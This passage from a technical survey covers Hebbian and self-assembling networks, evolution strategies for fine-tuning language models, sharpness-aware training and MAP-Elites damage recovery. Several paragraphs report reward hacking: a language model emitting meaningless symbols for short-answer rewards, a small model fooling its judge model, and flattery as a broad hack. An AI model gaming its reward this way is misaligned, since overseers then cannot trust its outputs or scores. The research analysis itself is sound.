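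Suppose a connection has η = 0.1, A = 0.5, B = −0.2, C = 0.1 and D = 0.05, and the neurons it joins have activities x = 0.8 and y = 0.5. The four terms are 0.20, −0.16, 0.05 and 0.05. Multiplying their sum, 0.14, by η gives a weight increase of 0.014. If y is −0.5 instead, the terms add up to −0.36 and the weight falls by 0.036. The only signals the rule needs are the activities of these two neurons, with no reward or error signal.

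An evolution strategy finds the coefficients, and the weights start at random values in every new life. Najarro and Risi tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot whose network had 12,288 weights and therefore 61,440 coefficients. They trained the network on two bodies, one intact and one with a damaged right front leg, and then tested it on a body with a damaged left front leg. For comparison, they used the same evolution strategy to find fixed weights for an identical network. The table shows the average distance travelled over 100 trials.

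| Body | In training? | Hebbian rules | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Damaged right front leg | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Damaged left front leg | No | 452 | 68 |

The Hebbian network kept 43% of its intact performance on the unfamiliar body and the fixed network kept 4%, but the fixed network was much better on the bodies it knew. These are the best results from a single evolutionary run. Across five runs, no fixed network could walk with the unfamiliar damage, while the Hebbian networks varied widely and only some coped. Najarro and Risi suspect that reliable adaptation would need training on many kinds of damage, which is also how automata learn reliable repair.

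The Hebbian network could also repair its own weights. When Najarro and Risi set a third of them to zero for one time step, the robot faltered but recovered within a few steps. An ordinary network cannot restore erased weights because it stores what it has learned only in those weights. The Hebbian network stores it in the coefficients and can rebuild the weights from them. The weights never organised themselves when random coefficients replaced the evolved ones. The zeroing test left the coefficients intact, so it does not show that the network could survive damage to them. It also let the zeroed connections start changing again immediately, which permanently broken connections could not do.

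*Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Complex Animal-Inspired Robots* (2025) later extended the leg tests. Its Hebbian network kept a robot walking at about 5 cm per second with either its left front or right hind leg locked in place, and at about 4 cm per second with both front legs locked.

A network may not need separate coefficients for every connection. In his essay *The Future of Artificial Intelligence is Self-Organizing and Self-Assembling* (2021), Risi describes work with Joachim Pedersen that repeatedly merged similar rules until many connections shared a rule. This reduced the 61,440 coefficients to 1,920 and made the robot more robust.

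When such a network's weights change, it may not be learning. In *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026) found that the weights grew without limit under the plain Hebbian rule, which they prevented by dividing each layer's weights by the largest one after every update. When the weights changed at every step of the controller, they usually kept oscillating, and stopping the updates made the robot much worse at moving because the changing weights had become part of what produced its gait. When the weights changed less often and responded to activity averaged over several steps, they usually settled at a fixed point, and stopping the updates then mattered little. This is relevant to safety because an engineer who freezes a misbehaving network to inspect it may preserve the behaviour if the weights have settled, but not if they are still oscillating.

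### Random connections that build a learning circuit

In all these systems, an outside search designs the rules for change. Work that MIT publicised in October 2026 moves more of the learning process into the network. The announcement, Michalowski's *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (2026), describes randomly connected units that follow simple instructions to reshape themselves into an effective network. The underlying paper, *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (Liao, Ziyin and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *PNAS* that month.

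Backpropagation, the backward pass that gradient descent relies on, sends the error through an exact mirror image of the forward connections. Biologists doubt that brains have such mirrored connections, and earlier alternatives still assumed a fixed pairing between forward and backward neurons. Liao and colleagues wanted an alternative in which the pairing forms by itself.

The network has a forward stream, which classifies an image, and a feedback stream, which carries the error back. Two sets of connections run within the streams, and two run between them. The connections between streams only deliver signals that guide learning and do not drive activity. All four sets start with random weights and follow nearly the same local rule. Each weight changes in proportion to the sending neuron's activity times a signal arriving at the receiving neuron, and also decays slightly at every step.

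The proof that the links between streams align is short. Let V be the weights from the forward stream to the feedback stream at one layer, and U the weights that run the other way, arranged so that matching entries join the same two neurons. If both sets have the same learning rate, each pair of matching entries receives the same increase, because both depend on the same two activities. Subtracting one update from the other cancels the increases and leaves only the decay γ:

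$$V(t) - U(t) = (1-\gamma)^t\,\bigl[V(0) - U(0)\bigr]$$

With γ = 0.01, the mismatch falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 steps and to under 1% after 500, whatever the starting weights.

For the whole network to learn, the full route the error takes must also match the forward computation. Liao and colleagues prove that if this second mismatch is small, the forward weights change approximately as under gradient descent, with learning rates that the network itself has shaped. They do not prove that the mismatch becomes small, but it usually shrank on most layers when training was stable.

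Liao and colleagues tested the method on seven collections of small images, including handwritten digits, street numbers, tissue samples and chest X-rays. The networks were fully connected, with 200 neurons per layer in the tests of width and alignment. The method scored higher than backpropagation on six collections, but the largest lead was only 1.6 percentage points (51.9% against 50.4% on CIFAR-10). They picked the best of 64 combinations of learning rates, so leads this small are weak evidence that the method learns better. Both CIFAR-10 scores are also low by current standards, since networks with designs better suited to images passed 90% more than a decade ago.

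All four sets of connections had to be able to change. When only the forward weights could change, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 40%, no better than a linear model's. Accuracy rose to roughly 46% when the links from the feedback stream to the forward stream could change too.

Training can become unstable in deeper networks. Liao and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers stably, but a run with four hidden layers and the same settings broke down. They chose this run to illustrate the failure, and say that tuning the learning rates can often prevent it. In the commentary *The Self-Assembling Brain*, Huh (2026) explains that small routing errors compound as feedback passes back through successive layers. He adds that the feedback stream does not depend on whether each forward neuron is active, which may matter more on harder tasks.

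The designers still supply the two streams, the local rules and the error signal. Companion work removes the two streams and uses evolution to grow and prune connections in a random pool of 4 or 100 neurons. However, the designers still fix where the error enters. The network builds its own learning circuit, but its objective comes from outside, as we would expect from Ashby's argument. The aim was to explain brains, and the experiments did not test whether a damaged network could rebuild its learning circuit.

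### The case from developmental biology

In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, Erden and Faltings (2025) argue that development should reshape AI as it has reshaped the theory of evolution. For most of the twentieth century, biologists explained evolution as a slow statistical shift in a population's genes and left out how bodies develop. That made it hard to explain why bodies consist of repeated, modular and nested parts, or why complex forms have appeared at an accelerating rate. Evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how development shapes evolution, helped explain both.

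Erden and Faltings see the same gap in machine learning, where training gradually adjusts weights to reduce an average error, regardless of structure. Because of this, they argue, training on a new task destroys knowledge of old ones, since the gradient is computed only from the new data. The resulting network is also too tangled for engineers to take apart, check or modify. They propose learning systems that build organised structure as they grow, for instance by producing varied parts and keeping those that work.

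Risi's argument is more directly about robustness. A system of many simple parts with no central controller can keep working after losing some of them, and the process that built it can also repair it. But he also explains that such systems are hard to train because nobody can steer them directly, and often the only way to find out what a set of growth rules will produce is to run it. Inspecting a developmental program for safety is therefore no substitute for testing the networks it grows, and one program can grow many different networks.

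The weaknesses raised in the analogy with evolution are real, but the analogy does not show that development would fix them. Replaying old examples during training already limits forgetting, although Erden and Faltings consider this impractical over a long lifetime. Growth does not guarantee readable structure either. Plantec and colleagues saw no noticeable structures in their grown networks, and found that the learning mechanisms varied too much between runs to draw general conclusions.

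Critics can also object that grown and self-modifying networks are small and do worse than conventional ones on standard tasks. This is still largely true in 2026, but the gap depends on the method. Dittrich and colleagues compared Hebbian networks with 16 hidden neurons to several alternatives on simulated walking and swimming. The table gives average scores for their version with slow, averaged updates. The gradient-trained networks used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and the larger ones had two layers of 64 neurons.

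| Task | Evolved, fixed weights | Evolved, Hebbian | PPO, 16 neurons | PPO, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 362 | 364 | 134 | 136 |
| Hopper | 4,186 | 4,100 | 2,641 | 4,069 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,169 | 7,394 | 3,723 | 9,645 |
| Walker2D | 4,311 | 4,047 | 4,023 | 7,948 |

At equal size, the Hebbian networks matched or beat the gradient-trained ones on every task. The larger gradient-trained networks scored 30% higher on HalfCheetah and nearly twice as high on Walker2D. Since all the Hebbian networks were small, the comparison cannot separate the effects of size and training method.

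Networks grown by developmental programs are further behind. The largest network Najarro and colleagues grew for a task had 106 neurons. Plantec and colleagues acknowledge that their lifelong version does not yet perform as well as standard reinforcement-learning architectures.

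## Evolutionary search that selects for robustness

In most of the experiments on grown and self-rewiring networks, researchers used an evolution strategy to find the rules, aiming only for a good score on the task. But the way a search scores its candidates also affects how well the solution it finds handles change. Scoring a candidate by how altered copies of it perform tends to produce networks that tolerate small changes to their weights. A search can also keep a large archive of different solutions, so that there are others to try when one stops working.

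### The average over altered copies

An ordinary search looks for the weights θ with the highest fitness f(θ). As Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, point out, an evolution strategy has a different objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\bigl[f(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\bigr]$$

Here J is the average fitness of altered copies centred on θ. The list ε holds one random number per weight, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets how widely the copies spread around θ. J is also the numerator of the average robustness score R_avg when the perturbation is random noise in the weights.

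Suppose a network has a single weight and earns a reward in only two regions: a narrow peak, with a reward of 10 within 0.05 of its centre, and a plateau, with a reward of 8 within 1 of its centre. The search adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy's weight. With σ = 0.5, copies of a network at the centre of the peak stay on it only 8% of the time, so the expected reward is about 0.8. Copies of a network at the centre of the plateau stay on it 95% of the time, for an expected reward of about 7.6. With σ = 0.01, practically no copy falls off either one, and the expected rewards are 10 and 8. The search favours the peak when σ is below about 0.039 and the plateau when it is above, so the choice of σ determines how strongly the search selects for robustness.

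To climb J, the algorithm draws N random lists ε, measures the reward R of each altered copy, and updates the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad Z_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

where α is the step size, and μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the N rewards. Take four copies of the one-weight network with ε values of 1.2, −0.5, 0.3 and −1.0 and rewards of 6, 3, 5 and 2. The standardised rewards Z are 1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and −1.26. Multiplying each by its ε and averaging gives 0.82, so with α = 0.1 the weight rises by 0.082. Copies with a higher weight did better, and the weight moves up. (Early versions used ranks or raw rewards instead of Z, but recent work on language models uses this form.)

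### A walking robot with 167,000 weights

Lehman and colleagues first ran the method on toy landscapes with two weights. One of them, the Donut, is a hill with a small hole of zero fitness at its summit. With σ = 0.16, the evolution strategy settled in the middle of the hole. The network there scored zero, but the average across the cloud was excellent because most of the cloud lay on the high ground around the hole. On another landscape, where fitness rises along a narrowing path, a wide cloud got stuck early while ordinary gradient-following reached the end. Selection for robustness can therefore reduce performance, and in an extreme case the network that engineers deploy is worse than its altered copies.

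They then used a standard test in which a network with about 167,000 weights controls a simulated humanoid that has to walk fast without wasting energy. An evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and a gradient method called TRPO each trained walkers to a fitness of about 6,000, which usually indicates a competent gait. The genetic algorithm altered its candidates with the same kind of noise as the evolution strategy, but it kept the best-scoring 5% of individuals and never averaged over a candidate's copies. TRPO followed the gradient of the reward and never altered weights at random.

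For each walker, Lehman and colleagues made 1,000 altered copies and measured each copy's average reward over 100 trials. The robustness score is the median copy's reward divided by the unaltered walker's, so a score of 0.5 means the typical copy does half as well. With ten walkers tested per method, those from the evolution strategy scored significantly higher than the others.

TRPO's walkers also scored significantly higher than the genetic algorithm's, even when the latter faced only the weaker noise they had evolved with (σ = 0.00224, about a ninth of the evolution strategy's 0.02). Evolution alone is therefore not enough to produce robustness. A genetic algorithm rewards a robust parent only indirectly, through offspring that survive mutation, and this pressure is weak when mutations are small and the best candidates pass unchanged into the next generation. Larger mutations should strengthen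 the pressure, but with them the genetic algorithm stopped making progress because too few of the offspring worked at all.

The comparison favours the evolution strategy in one way, because its walkers faced exactly the noise they had trained on. Lehman and colleagues speculate that walkers with robust weights might also cope better with noisy surroundings or new opponents, but did not test this. They also leave open whether a drive towards robustness helps or hinders evolvability.

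Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, argue that the distinction behind this work fades in large networks. Finite differences estimates a slope without calculus by nudging the weights and measuring how much the output changes. In a network with d weights, nearly all random perturbations have about the same length, σ√d. For the walker that length is 8.2, with a spread of about 0.014, so the cloud of perturbations is a thin shell. Raisbeck and colleagues prove that on such a shell, evolution strategies and finite differences give the same direction, apart from sampling noise.

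The proof is sound, but it compares the evolution strategy with a finite-difference method that uses perturbations of the same size. When σ is large, both methods follow the slope of the cloud's average. Raisbeck and colleagues say that this matches the slope at the centre only if σ is small, and they doubt that an evolution strategy can work well otherwise. The walkers are evidence against that doubt, because noise with σ = 0.02 hurt TRPO's walkers far more than the evolution strategy's. At that scale, optimising the centre was clearly different from optimising its surroundings.

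### Evolution strategies on language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned whole language models by random perturbation, using 30 copies per step and without computing gradients. They saved memory by storing only the random seed behind each perturbation and regenerating the noise when needed. Earlier evolution strategies had needed 10,000 or more copies per step for networks a thousand times smaller, and researchers had assumed for years that random perturbation could not train a network with billions of weights.

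Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The alternatives were several versions of PPO and GRPO. GRPO is another reinforcement-learning method, which samples a group of answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. The table shows accuracy in per cent, using the best reinforcement-learning result for each model.

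| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy outperformed the reinforcement-learning methods on every model, even though Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for it throughout and tuned the other methods separately for each model.

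Other groups have not found such a clear lead for the evolution strategy. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GRPO on four tasks and two models, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. On Countdown with the smallest Llama model, their evolution strategy reached 15.2%, close to the 16.8% in the table, but their GRPO reached 37.6%. For that model at least, the results differ because of how well each team got GRPO to work. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 72.07% for the plain evolution strategy and 73.26% for GRPO. Their variant, which gives more weight to informative problems, reached 73.53%.

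Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that whether GRPO or an evolution strategy scores higher depends on how many attempts the model gets at each question. They trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on GSM8K with each method and tested it on six tasks. With one attempt per question, GRPO averaged 47.1% and the evolution strategy 45.9%. When one correct answer in 32 attempts was enough, the evolution strategy averaged 80.4% and GRPO 77.0%, which was below the model's 78.6% before this training. The model trained with GRPO had narrowed to fewer ways of answering than the one trained with the evolution strategy.

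The result most relevant to safety concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-weight Qwen model for short answers, but not for correct ones. When trained with GRPO and little or no penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. A stronger penalty stopped this. Training with the evolution strategy reached a similar reward without such a penalty and never led to reward hacking.

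They explain the difference with the same argument about peaks and plateaus. A hack is typically a narrow peak, and if slightly altered copies of a hacking model no longer hack, their average reward is low. This is plausible, but the experiment tested only one reward on one model, with four runs per setting, and did not measure how narrow the hacks were. Averaging over copies also would not steer the search away from broad hacks. For example, a model that flatters its users will probably keep flattering them after small changes to its weights, so if flattery earns a good reward, the average will stay high.

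It is also unclear whether the robustness of Lehman and colleagues' walkers carries over to language models. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) compared the altered copies with the model at the centre throughout training. Early on, a good share of the copies were better than the centre. Later, all 30 were worse at nearly every step, yet the centre kept improving. By the 500th step on small Sudoku puzzles, copies made with the training noise scored several standard deviations below the centre, whereas the same noise had hardly changed the original model's average score. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a model that cannot yet solve the puzzles has little to lose. But the noise would not lower the score this much if the trained model were in the middle of a plateau.

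Training can still progress because some copies perform less badly than others. Nearly all of them lie at the same distance from the centre, so curvature worsens their performance by about the same amount, and the remaining differences show which directions are better. The algorithm's step is also much shorter than the perturbations. With 7 billion weights, σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and 30 copies, each perturbation is about 84 long and each step about 8, which is short enough to stay near the top of the hill.

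A little algebra explains why this need not lead to flat ground. For small σ,

$$J(\theta) \approx f(\theta) - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,Q(\theta)$$

where tr Q adds up how sharply fitness curves downwards in every direction around θ. The second term is the penalty for sitting on a sharp peak. It can steer the search only if the curvature differs from place to place, since a penalty that is the same everywhere gives no reason to move. Dailey and colleagues explain their results with a model in which the curvature is constant, and it fits the data well. If real language models are close to this near their pretrained weights, fine-tuning with an evolution strategy may add little robustness. Applying the same noise to a model that GRPO had trained to the same score would be a direct test.

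### Forgetting and the random walk

Evolution strategies may worsen catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities that Erden and Faltings criticise in ordinary training. Abdi and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Under the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO.

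Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain where the distance comes from. Most directions in the space of weights have no effect on the task. Gradient descent has no slope to follow in those directions and stays put. An evolution strategy adds up random perturbations, which never cancel exactly, so in every irrelevant direction the weights take a random walk. The expected squared distance after T steps is

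$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T - \theta_0\rVert^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\, T\, d}{N}$$

Hoy and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, with 100 steps per task, α = 0.00075 and N = 30. The formula gives a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. They measured 87.28 and 173.00, a close match even though the formula includes nothing about the tasks. With GRPO, the distances were 1.00 and 1.84.

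The two methods nevertheless reached similar accuracy while changing the weights in nearly perpendicular directions (the cosine of the angle between the changes was around 0.0001). When Hoy and colleagues mixed the two sets of weights in various proportions, the mixtures did about as well as the two trained models. So the two solutions lie on the same broad plateau for these tasks, although GRPO's is near the starting point and the evolution strategy's is far from it.

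Weight changes that barely affect the trained tasks can still affect other abilities. Over the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the score rose by 2.2 points under the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. The clearest damage was in a single run with a Llama model, where accuracy on Countdown under the evolution strategy fell from 37.4% just after training on it to 20.3% after three more tasks. Under GRPO it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. Training for 300 steps per task instead of 100 made the evolution strategy's forgetting distinctly worse.

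Ba and colleagues dispute that distance causes forgetting. Their evolution strategy moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but their models mostly kept their abilities on tasks they had not trained on. Most of the movement was also irrelevant to the task, since resetting the great majority of the changed weights to their old values reduced accuracy only a little. They attribute the earlier result from Abdi and colleagues to overfitting, because it came from training on only 200 examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 per task, so their results fit this explanation too. But both studies combined small training sets with long random walks, and separating the two would take runs that vary one while holding the other fixed. Ba and colleagues also warn that the losses may be uneven across tasks and may build up when a deployed model has to learn repeatedly.

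For safety, checking whether fine-tuning changes a model's refusals and honesty is more important than checking its score on a general knowledge benchmark. A random walk through billions of weights changes whatever the task's reward does not constrain, and a reward for solving arithmetic puzzles does not constrain refusals or honesty. Qiu and colleagues, however, expect models fine-tuned this way to be less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. They infer this from the lower rate of reward hacking, but the drift results are a good reason to measure it directly.

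### Looking for flat ground with gradients

Gradient descent can also favour robust weights if the objective asks for them. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, does this with a worst case instead of an average:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} \; L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose loss L stays low even after the most damaging change of length ρ or less. In practice, the algorithm takes a small step from the current weights towards higher loss and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient to them. Each update takes about twice as much computation as usual because it needs two gradients, one to choose the step and one to update the weights.

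Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether language models trained this way survive later changes better. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the loss on the original data rises by roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

where κ is the curvature in the direction of the move. Forgetting should therefore depend on both distance and sharpness, which helps to make sense of the dispute over evolution strategies. A move 87 times as long does about 7,600 times the damage at equal curvature, so the evolution strategy can do as well as it does only because nearly all of its movement is in directions that are almost flat. (The formula holds only for small moves, and Watts and colleagues found that it usually overestimated the damage.)

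They applied SAM to a model with 1 billion weights during the last stage of pretraining, which used 50 billion fragments of text after an initial 4 trillion. The resulting model scored slightly lower on a group of benchmarks than one trained the same way without SAM (42.9 against 43.2). But it lost 31% less of its benchmark performance than the other model after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, 35% less after fine-tuning on general instructions, and 40% less when they rounded the weights to 4 bits to save memory. SAM did not help when they fine-tuned on a collection of texts about music, and they do not know why. In smaller models, SAM also reduced the damage from random noise in the weights, which is the perturbation that evolution strategies average over.

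So a designer who wants weights that tolerate change does not need evolution. Watts and colleagues got similar benefits in small models by using a higher learning rate or by shortening the final period in which the rate is lowered. They showed robustness in general language ability, but SAM cannot distinguish abilities that developers want to keep from ones they want to train away.

Flatness may also help against reward hacking under gradient training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalised the size of the gradient, which pushes training towards flat regions. In one experiment, a small model learned mathematics with a larger model as judge. Without the penalty, the gradient grew sharply just as the small model began to fool the judge, and its true accuracy collapsed. The penalty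 prevented this. They argue that if very similar answers get very different rewards, at least one of the rewards must be wrong, so sharp peaks in the reward are suspect. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the method avoids regions that are flat but wrong. The evidence for the evolution strategy has the same gap.

### An archive instead of a single winner

All of these methods produce a single network that tolerates small changes. Tolerance to noise in the weights will not help a robot that has lost a leg, because the best way to walk may now be completely different. An archive of varied solutions is better suited to this kind of damage.

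*Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, the standard algorithm for building such an archive. The designer first chooses a few features that describe how a solution behaves, rather than how well it performs, and divides their possible values into a grid. For a walking robot, the features might be the fraction of time each leg touches the ground. The algorithm fills some cells with random solutions, then repeats a cycle. It picks a solution from the archive at random, alters it slightly, and tests the altered version to find its fitness and its cell. If the cell is empty, the algorithm stores the new solution there. Otherwise, it keeps the fitter of the two solutions.

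A solution competes only with others that behave the same way, so a slow but unusual gait survives until a faster version of that gait appears. Such solutions are often useful intermediate steps, because an altered version of one can land in a different cell of the archive and outperform the solution stored there. An ordinary genetic algorithm would discard them early. Some agents that rewrite their own code keep archives for the same reason.

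Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals*, used MAP-Elites to let a real six-legged robot recover from damage. The robot's controller had 36 adjustable settings. They classified gaits by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, with five levels per leg, which gives a grid of 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Before any damage occurred, the algorithm used a simulation of the intact robot to fill about 13,000 cells, each with the fastest gait it had found of that kind. This took about two weeks of computing.

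When the real robot is damaged, its old gait slows down, and it starts to test others from the archive. It does not try to work out what is broken. Each test corrects its expectations about similar gaits. After a single test of gait x₁, the expected speed of any other gait x is

$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k(x, x_1)\,\bigl[r_1 - P(x_1)\bigr]$$

where P is the speed in simulation, r₁ is the measured speed, and k is the similarity of the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose the archive promises 0.30 metres per second for a gait that leans heavily on a leg that has just broken, and the robot manages 0.05. The shortfall is 0.25. A gait with a similarity of 0.8 and a promised speed of 0.28 drops to 0.08, while one with a similarity of 0.1 and a promised speed of 0.26 drops only to about 0.24. The robot therefore tries something quite different next. The full method combines all the tests so far and adds a bonus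 for gaits it is unsure about. It stops when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the best speed it still expects from any gait.

Cully and colleagues damaged the robot in five ways, including cutting the power to a leg and removing two legs. Each time, it found a working gait in under two minutes, after a few short tests. The new gaits were several times as fast as the standard gait on the same damaged body. A robotic arm also recovered from 14 different kinds of joint damage. The walking robot did much worse when it searched the 36 settings directly, without the archive.

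The robot can still walk after damage because it has alternative gaits and a quick way of choosing among them, although none of the individual gaits is robust. This approach also has a safety advantage over a single tolerant network. All the robot's fallback behaviours exist before it is damaged, so its designers can inspect the archive and delete the dangerous ones, although a familiar gait may produce unfamiliar movements on a damaged body.

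The archive can also contain solutions that nobody anticipated. One cell in the grid is reserved for gaits in which no foot touches the ground. The researchers assumed it would stay empty, but the algorithm found a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows.

The method has other limits. The designer has to guess in advance which features will matter after damage, and the search fails if every archived gait depends on the same broken part. The robot also needs a reliable measure of its own performance. In the original experiments each test was a separate trial, but a robot in a collapsed building cannot return to the start between tests. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) removed this restriction in *Reset-Free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*. Their robot learns how damage has changed the effect of each archived movement while it continues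 towards its destination, and uses the corrected predictions to plan a route around obstacles. In *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-Based Online Adaptation in Robotics*, Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret (2020) prepared several archives for different situations, such as a blocked joint or a slippery floor, and the robot selected the one that fitted best.

MAP-Elites usually tests each candidate once. When results vary between trials, a fragile solution can score well by luck and keep its cell indefinitely, even when the search finds better ones. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by also selecting for solutions that behave the same way each time.

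Small random alterations worked for the original controller, which had only 36 settings, but they rarely improve a neural network with many thousands of weights. *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (Colas, Madhavan and colleagues, 2020) combined the archive with averaging by replacing these alterations with steps of an evolution strategy. Every solution entering the archive then came from a search guided by the average score of its altered copies. The resulting archive let a simulated four-legged robot recover from damage to its joints, a task on which ordinary MAP-Elites failed.

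## How the search process shapes a network's internal structure

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still respond very differently when their weights change. Lehman and colleagues' simulated walkers were similar in that they performed about equally well but tolerated different amounts of noise. Their networks were too large for anyone to see what caused the difference. Researchers have since compared networks small enough to draw neuron by neuron. They argue that gradient descent tends to leave a network disorderly inside even when its outputs are perfect, and that this disorder makes the network harder to build on.

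### Networks that draw pictures

The networks are compositional pattern-producing networks, each of which draws a single image. The network receives a pixel's coordinates x and y, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel produces the image. Because these pixels are the only inputs, the image is a complete record of the network's behaviour, which nobody could make for a language model. Researchers can also draw a picture of any hidden neuron by colouring each pixel according to how active the neuron is there.

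The neurons use a mixture of functions that make regular patterns easy to produce. A sine gives repetition, for instance, and a bell curve gives symmetry:

$$g(x) = 2e^{-x^2} - 1$$

The function g is 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If later neurons depend on x only through g, their outputs must also be the same on the left and right, so one early neuron can make the whole picture symmetrical.

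These networks usually come from NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an evolutionary algorithm that changes a network's wiring as well as its weights. It starts with very small networks. Most mutations adjust weights, and some add a neuron or a connection, so the networks grow over the generations. NEAT also numbers each addition so that it can line up the matching parts of two parent networks when it combines them.

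Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008, ran a version of NEAT in which visitors' choices replaced the fitness score. Visitors saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents and got a new generation of 15. They could publish images they liked for others to breed from. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 9,758 published images and their ancestry. The site set no target, and the ancestry of many images looks accidental. One car, for example, descends from a face, by way of an eye and a frog. However, evolution tends to fail when it is aimed directly at a known Picbreeder image.

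### The skull and its copy

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, trained a second network to draw the same skull as a network that Picbreeder users had bred. Gradient descent got stuck when they used the evolved network's sparse, irregular wiring, so they rewrote that network as an ordinary layered one that performs the same computation, replaced its weights with random ones, and ran gradient descent for 100,000 steps on all the pixels of a 256 × 256 image. The resulting skull looks identical to the original. The evolved weights were one possible solution in this layout, but gradient descent found a different one.

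In pictures of the evolved network's neurons, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and lasts to the output. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns, and different neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The copy's neurons show irregular patchworks of fine detail that have little to do with a skull. Left-right symmetry appears only in the copy's output layer, after 12 layers without it.

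Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink, while the rest of the skull stays recognisable. Changing weights in the copy produced only meaningless distortions. The paper's examples were chosen to show each network at its best, but the researchers also released the full set. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the fruit without changing anything else, while in the copy, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem.

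Kumar and colleagues call the copy's structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because information about one regularity is split into disconnected pieces, as when separate weights draw the left and right halves of a symmetrical skull. It is entangled because features that should be independent, such as the size of the apple and its stem, affect each other. The evolved networks come close to a *unified factored representation*, in which a single mechanism handles each regularity and independent features have separate mechanisms. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training towards a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tends to produce fractured and entangled structure, perhaps even in large language models.

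Their explanation is the order in which features were learned. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps of breeding, long before a face, and a face appeared before a skull. Each later feature therefore developed on a network that was already symmetrical. Gradient descent trained the network directly on the finished picture, and nothing in its loss favoured learning symmetry first. Thomas (2025) argues more generally in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* that training on outputs puts little pressure on a network's internal mechanisms.

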